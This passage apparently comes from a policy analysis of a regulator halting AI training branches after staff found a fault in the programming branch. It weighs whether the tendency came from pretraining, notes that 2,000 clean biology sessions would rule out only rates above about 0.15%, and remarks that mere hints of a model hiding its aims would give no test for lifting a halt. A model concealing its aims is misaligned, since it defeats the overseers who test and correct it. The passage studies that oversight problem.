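Halting only the programming branch could also be a mistake. If the tendency came from pretraining, the biology and office branches would have it too. Finding nothing in 2,000 biology sessions would rule out only rates above about 0.15%, half the rate in the programming branch. The official could halt all three branches to be safe, but that would stop two projects in which nobody had found a fault. The order also wouldn't apply to a rival using the same tasks and scoring system unless the regulator extended it to every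 developer that shared them.

This design also works only if staff have identified a specific fault. If they had found only hints that the model was hiding its aims, nobody could have written a test for ending the halt.
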